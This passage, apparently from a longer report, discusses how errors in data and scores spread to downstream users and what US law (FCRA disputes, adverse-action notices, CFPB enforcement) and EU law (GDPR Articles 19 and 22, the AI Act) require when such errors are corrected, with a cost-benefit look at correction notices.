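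Provenance records also don't detect that something has gone wrong. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem at Meta, where models often retrain on recent data every few hours or days. Suppose a new version of an app breaks the sound. Model inputs that depend on audio become wrong, and models retrained that day learn from them. When engineers repair the sound, the models get worse again because they have adapted to the fault. The usual test before release may not catch this, since the examples set aside for testing contain the same fault.

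One tool compares a summary of each new batch of data with summaries of many earlier batches, and warns engineers before a retrained model goes into use. In a case study at Instagram, its alerts were on average 2.1 times as likely to be right as those of an existing method. Accuracy mattered because engineers had already silenced an earlier system that raised too many false alarms. Once engineers confirm a fault, they can use provenance records to find which models were trained on the bad batch and which earlier version is safe to restore.

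## Legal duties to correct an error downstream

A firm with good records can find everyone who received a faulty entry, but the law determines whether it must tell them. In the United States, a credit bureau that deletes a false entry has to notify past recipients only if the consumer asks and names them. In the European Union, it generally has to notify them without being asked. In both places, the notice alone doesn't require a lender or landlord to reconsider a decision.

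### The American dispute process

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires consumer reporting agencies, including credit bureaus and tenant-screening firms, to "follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". Because the duty is about procedures, a false entry isn't in itself a violation. A bureau with careful matching rules may still put a relative's late payment in someone's file, and that person's main remedy is to dispute the entry.

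The U.S. Code's *Procedure in case of disputed accuracy* requires the agency to investigate free of charge, normally within 30 days, or 45 if the consumer sends more information during that time. Within five business days, the agency must tell the *furnisher*, the firm that supplied the entry, about the dispute. If the entry proves wrong or incomplete, or the agency can't verify it, the agency must delete or change it and tell the furnisher. It can't restore a deleted entry unless the furnisher certifies that the entry is complete and accurate. Without that rule, a lender's next monthly file could reintroduce the error.

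The big bureaus must also run a shared system through which a furnisher can report a correction to all of them. The law therefore has fairly thorough rules for sending corrections back to the source and to other bureaus.

The right to dispute errors applies to items in a person's file, so no consumer could have used it to prompt Equifax's notice to lenders about its faulty 2022 scores.

### Who hears about a deletion

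After a deletion, the consumer can ask the agency to notify anyone who received a report containing the item in the past six months, or in the past two years if the report was for employment. When it sends the results, the agency must tell the consumer about this right. But the consumer must name each recipient, and someone who applied to a dozen landlords through a website may not know who bought a report.

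The rule may not cover a landlord who received only a tenant score, because the report must have "contained" the deleted item, not just a score based on it.

The law mostly exempts *resellers*, which combine other agencies' data and pass it on. A reseller that receives a dispute has five business days to work out whether it caused the error. If it didn't, it forwards the dispute to the agency that supplied the data. The agency later sends the result to the reseller, which passes it to the consumer. Neither the reseller nor the agency has to tell the landlord unless the consumer asks.

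Applicants need to know that a report counted against them before they can start to correct it. Anyone who turns a person down because of a consumer report must therefore send an *adverse-action notice*, which names the agency that supplied the report and explains the rights to a free copy and to dispute errors. The notice doesn't name the agencies further up the chain. The Act also requires employers, but not landlords, to show applicants the report before rejecting them, which gives applicants a chance to object while the job is still open.

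### What happens when renters dispute an entry

Wu, Nelson and Kuehnhoff (2023), in *Digital Denials*, a report for the National Consumer Law Center, asked people who help renters what they had seen landlords do. The 253 respondents came from 35 states and Washington, D.C. Lawyers at legal aid and other nonprofit organisations made up 69%, and most of the rest were housing counsellors, private lawyers and other advocates. The table shows some of the answers to the questions about pending disputes (139 respondents) and corrections (129 respondents). Respondents could choose several answers.

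| Stage | What respondents had seen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| During a dispute | Landlord ignored it and rejected the applicant or rented to someone else | 86% |
| During a dispute | Landlord set the disputed item aside or treated the dispute as a mitigating factor | 27% |
| During a dispute | Landlord waited for the result | 17% |
| After a correction | The home was no longer available | 66% |
| After a correction | Landlord still wouldn't consider the applicant | 33% |
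| After a correction | Landlord was willing to reassess the application for another home | 27% |
| After a correction | Landlord was willing to reassess the application for the same home | 18% |

These figures are shares of respondents, not of disputes, so a lawyer who had seen one landlord ignore a dispute and ten others wait for the result would count towards both. Renters also tend to seek legal help when something has gone wrong, so successful disputes are probably underrepresented. The survey shows that people who work with renters in many states are familiar with these failures, but it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

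The timing problem is easier to accept because it follows from the law's own deadlines. An investigation can take 30 days, and a cheap apartment may be gone within a few. Respondents in seven states described this problem. A lawyer in Louisiana often skips the dispute and takes the evidence straight to the landlord. A lawyer in Virginia reported that many landlords' software won't let them set up an account for a new tenant until the screening program has accepted the applicant, so even a sympathetic landlord may have to wait for the correction to be processed. According to another, more hopeful response from Virginia, many landlords will run the application again after a successful dispute if the home is still free or the complex is large.

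Many disputes probably never begin. Asked about private landlords, 48% of respondents said that they rarely or never sent adverse-action notices.

### Enforcement in late 2026

Most courts have held that consumers can't sue over a missing adverse-action notice, so that duty depends on public enforcement. They can sue a consumer reporting agency that mishandles a dispute, but *TransUnion v. Ramirez* limits damages claims in federal court over errors the agency never disclosed to a third party.

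Federal enforcement has shrunk sharply. *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a December 2026 report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, found that the CFPB closed 83% of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases after changing its priorities. It has started one new case since then, whereas it used to start between 8 and 56 a year. Its staff fell by almost 40% between January 2025 and July 2026. *The Trump Administration's Plan for Protecting Consumers?* (Kroll, 2026) reports that the one new case ended in a $1 penalty. The CFPB says it aims to reduce the burden of regulation and stay within its legal authority.

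In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew its 2021 opinion against matching records by name alone. The accuracy duty hasn't changed, so a court could still find the practice illegal.

The FTC still takes action against landlords, but not mainly over screening errors. In November 2026, the FTC and four states accused Progress Residential, the country's largest manager of single-family rental homes, of charging more than its advertised rents (FTC, 2026).

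States can enforce the federal Act as well as their own laws, and the CFPB plans to leave more supervision to states that have "ample authority". GAO found that the CFPB hasn't defined this term, has stopped taking part in joint examinations with states, and has withdrawn from joint enforcement. In October 2025 the CFPB also issued an interpretation that the federal Act overrides many state laws on credit reporting, though courts don't have to follow that interpretation.

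State and local rules on tenant screening vary widely. Most of those Wu and colleagues describe cover what landlords must disclose or may consider. Louisiana, for example, requires landlords who charge an application fee to say whether they look at credit scores, and Philadelphia bars landlords from rejecting applicants based solely on a credit score. A rule like Philadelphia's can stop an error in a credit score from deciding a case, even if nobody finds the error. But lawyers in Philadelphia still saw online listings with exclusions that the city prohibits.

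Outsiders will also find it harder to see whether corrections work. Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database* reports that the CFPB announced in August 2026 that it would stop publishing consumers' own accounts of their complaints. Unlike a count of complaints, these accounts can show where a correction stalled.

### Europe's duty to tell recipients

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can have inaccurate data about them corrected. Article 19 then requires the organisation that made the correction to tell each recipient of the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This duty has no six-month limit. The person doesn't have to request the notices or name the recipients, but can ask who they are. If the Dutch tax authority had deleted a false fraud flag at someone's request, it would have had to tell the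 other public bodies that had received the flag.

A Belgian telephone subscriber asked Proximus, a directory publisher, to stop listing their number. Proximus complied, but its system then processed a routine update from the subscriber's phone company, and the number reappeared. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that regulators could require such a publisher to tell the phone company that supplied the data, and the other directories that received it, about the subscriber's request. The American rule on restoring deleted entries also addresses this problem, but it leaves it to the consumer to have past recipients notified.

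A recipient that learns of a correction must keep its own data accurate, but Article 19 doesn't require it to recalculate a score or reopen a refusal. A firm might also benefit from keeping poor records, because it could then argue that finding the recipients would take disproportionate effort. Organisations send correction notices to each other privately, so there is little public evidence of how often they send them or what recipients do next. On paper the European duty reaches further than the American one, but there is no equivalent of the American survey to show how far it reaches in practice.

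### When the score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Scoring firms used to argue that it didn't apply to them because their customers made the decisions. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, took this position after a bank refused a loan to a woman with a poor SCHUFA score.

The Court of Justice rejected the argument in December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. The bank could not explain how the score had been calculated, and the court was concerned that the applicant would have nobody to get an explanation from if the bureau's score did not count as a decision.

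A firm whose score counts as a decision needs one of three justifications: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the firm relies on contract or consent, the person can demand human review and contest the result. These duties fall on the upstream firm, which can correct an error for all its customers at once.

In a Connecticut case summarised by Wu and colleagues, a US federal district court took a different view of a similar arrangement. The plaintiffs presented evidence that leasing staff had "reflexively implemented" the recommendations of a SafeRent product that screened criminal records, but the court held that the housing provider, not the product, decided who qualified. The two rulings don't conflict, because the cases arose under different law, but how staff used the recommendations would have been central under the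 European test.

The court in Luxembourg didn't specify how strongly a lender must draw on a credit score to meet the test. A lender that combines the score with five other features could argue that it doesn't draw strongly on any of them. The question is even harder when a credit score feeds into a tenant score and the landlord sees only the tenant score.

An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation good enough for them to understand and challenge the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, press release, 2025). The firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, but doesn't have to hand over the algorithm. If it claims a trade secret, a court or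 regulator can examine the material privately and decide what to disclose (Data Protection Hub, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*).

The judgment suggests that it may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. Suppose the firm tells an applicant that removing one unpaid bill would lift them over the minimum. If the bill belongs to someone else, the applicant now knows which entry to have corrected, which a general description of the scoring method wouldn't have revealed. The correction then triggers the duty to tell recipients.

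The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, in a separate package from the changes to the AI Act that became law in July 2026.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the developers, or *providers*, of *high-risk* systems, which include those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The credit category excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the provider of a bank's fraud detection system may not have these duties even when a fraud flag leads to the refusal of a loan.

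Several of the duties apply to errors that pass between systems:

- Providers must document where their training data came from and check the data for errors and bias.
- Systems must log events automatically, and providers and users must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.
- A firm that supplies a component, such as a model, must agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs.
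- A provider that finds its system doesn't comply must fix, withdraw or disable it and inform the organisations using it.

The last of these duties is the closest to a product recall. If a hiring platform found that a version of its model broke the Act's accuracy requirements, it would have to tell the employers using that version. The provision doesn't require the platform or the employers to tell rejected applicants. An employer that had kept its logs for only six months might also be unable to identify everyone the faulty version had scored.

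These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the industry association Leaseurope. The delay covers systems used in employment and credit assessment (National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026)). The same amendment gives firms a broader legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). This could help them find errors concentrated in one group.

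Separate duties for general-purpose models, such as large language models, began to apply in August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers must publish a summary of their training content, and the official template for it covers synthetic data. They must also give technical information to firms that build on their models. A summary can show that a model was trained on another model's output, which is useful if that other model later turns out to be faulty. It won't identify the affected examples, and the Act doesn't require the faulty model's developer to tell everyone who trained on its output about the error.

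### Banks and models that depend on other models

In *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7, 2011), the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, advised U.S. banks to consider the risk from all their models together, including models that interact or rely on the same data. They also said that a bank developing a model should evaluate how its results affect other models that use them as inputs. A bank that did this before an update could find out whether a more accurate upstream model would make a downstream one worse.

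In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced SR 11-7. It keeps the advice on risks from dependencies and shared data but drops the sentence about testing how a model affects other models that use its results. A bank could still run that test as part of assessing its combined risk. The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

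The guidance does not cover generative AI, AI agents, or purely rule-based programs with no statistical theory behind them. A bank might therefore apply it to a credit model, but not to a language model that summarises applicants' documents for the credit model or to a fixed rule that turns the credit model's score into a refusal. The supervisors plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

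There was a case for revising the 2011 guidance. The law firm Davis Polk notes that many people considered it too prescriptive, yet unclear in important areas. A small bank also gains little from elaborate tests of a model that affects few decisions. But a dependency test costs least before a model goes into use, and the team that builds an upstream model has little reason of its own to fund one.

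Neither version is designed to deliver corrections to consumers. The 2026 text defines model risk as potential adverse *financial* consequences, whereas the 2011 text referred to adverse consequences more generally. A bank that wrongly refuses a reliable borrower loses some profit, but that loss may be much smaller than the borrower's.

### Are notices worth the cost?

Firms can reasonably object that telling every past recipient about every correction would be expensive and mostly pointless. Many recipients will have closed the application long ago. Some deletions also remove accurate entries that the furnisher failed to verify in time. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from 3.2 million in 2024, and that the agency blames abuse by credit repair firms and social media influencers. If credit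 repair firms also get accurate debts deleted, automatic notices would spread those deletions. A notice can also harm the person it is meant to help by reminding a former employer of a debt it had forgotten.

If few Americans use their right to have corrections sent to past recipients of a report, that would be weak evidence that they don't want it, because they have to request each notice and know who received the report. The possible benefit is also large compared with the cost of an electronic message. In the FTC's 2012 study of credit reports, about one person in four with a confirmed error moved to a better risk tier after the correction. If each person's report had gone to three recent recipients, a bureau would send about 12 notices for every person whose tier changed, at a total cost of $12 if each notice cost $1. Paying 8% instead of 7% on a five-year, $20,000 car loan costs about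 $570 more in interest. Borrowers would therefore save more than the notices cost if just over 2% of the tier changes led a lender to lower a loan's rate by that much.

The calculation assumes that lenders sometimes act on a notice, and it supports a narrower duty than notifying every recipient of every change. A bureau could automatically notify recent recipients when it confirms that an entry was false, let the consumer opt out, and send no notice when it deletes an entry only because nobody verified it. Lenders would also need a reason to act, such as a duty to reprice an open loan.

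Even an instant notice wouldn't help a renter whose dispute takes 30 days to resolve. Applying the existing rule for employers to landlords would probably help more. If landlords had to show applicants the report before refusing them, and hold the home for even two or three days, applicants would have time to point out that an eviction record lists someone else's date of birth.
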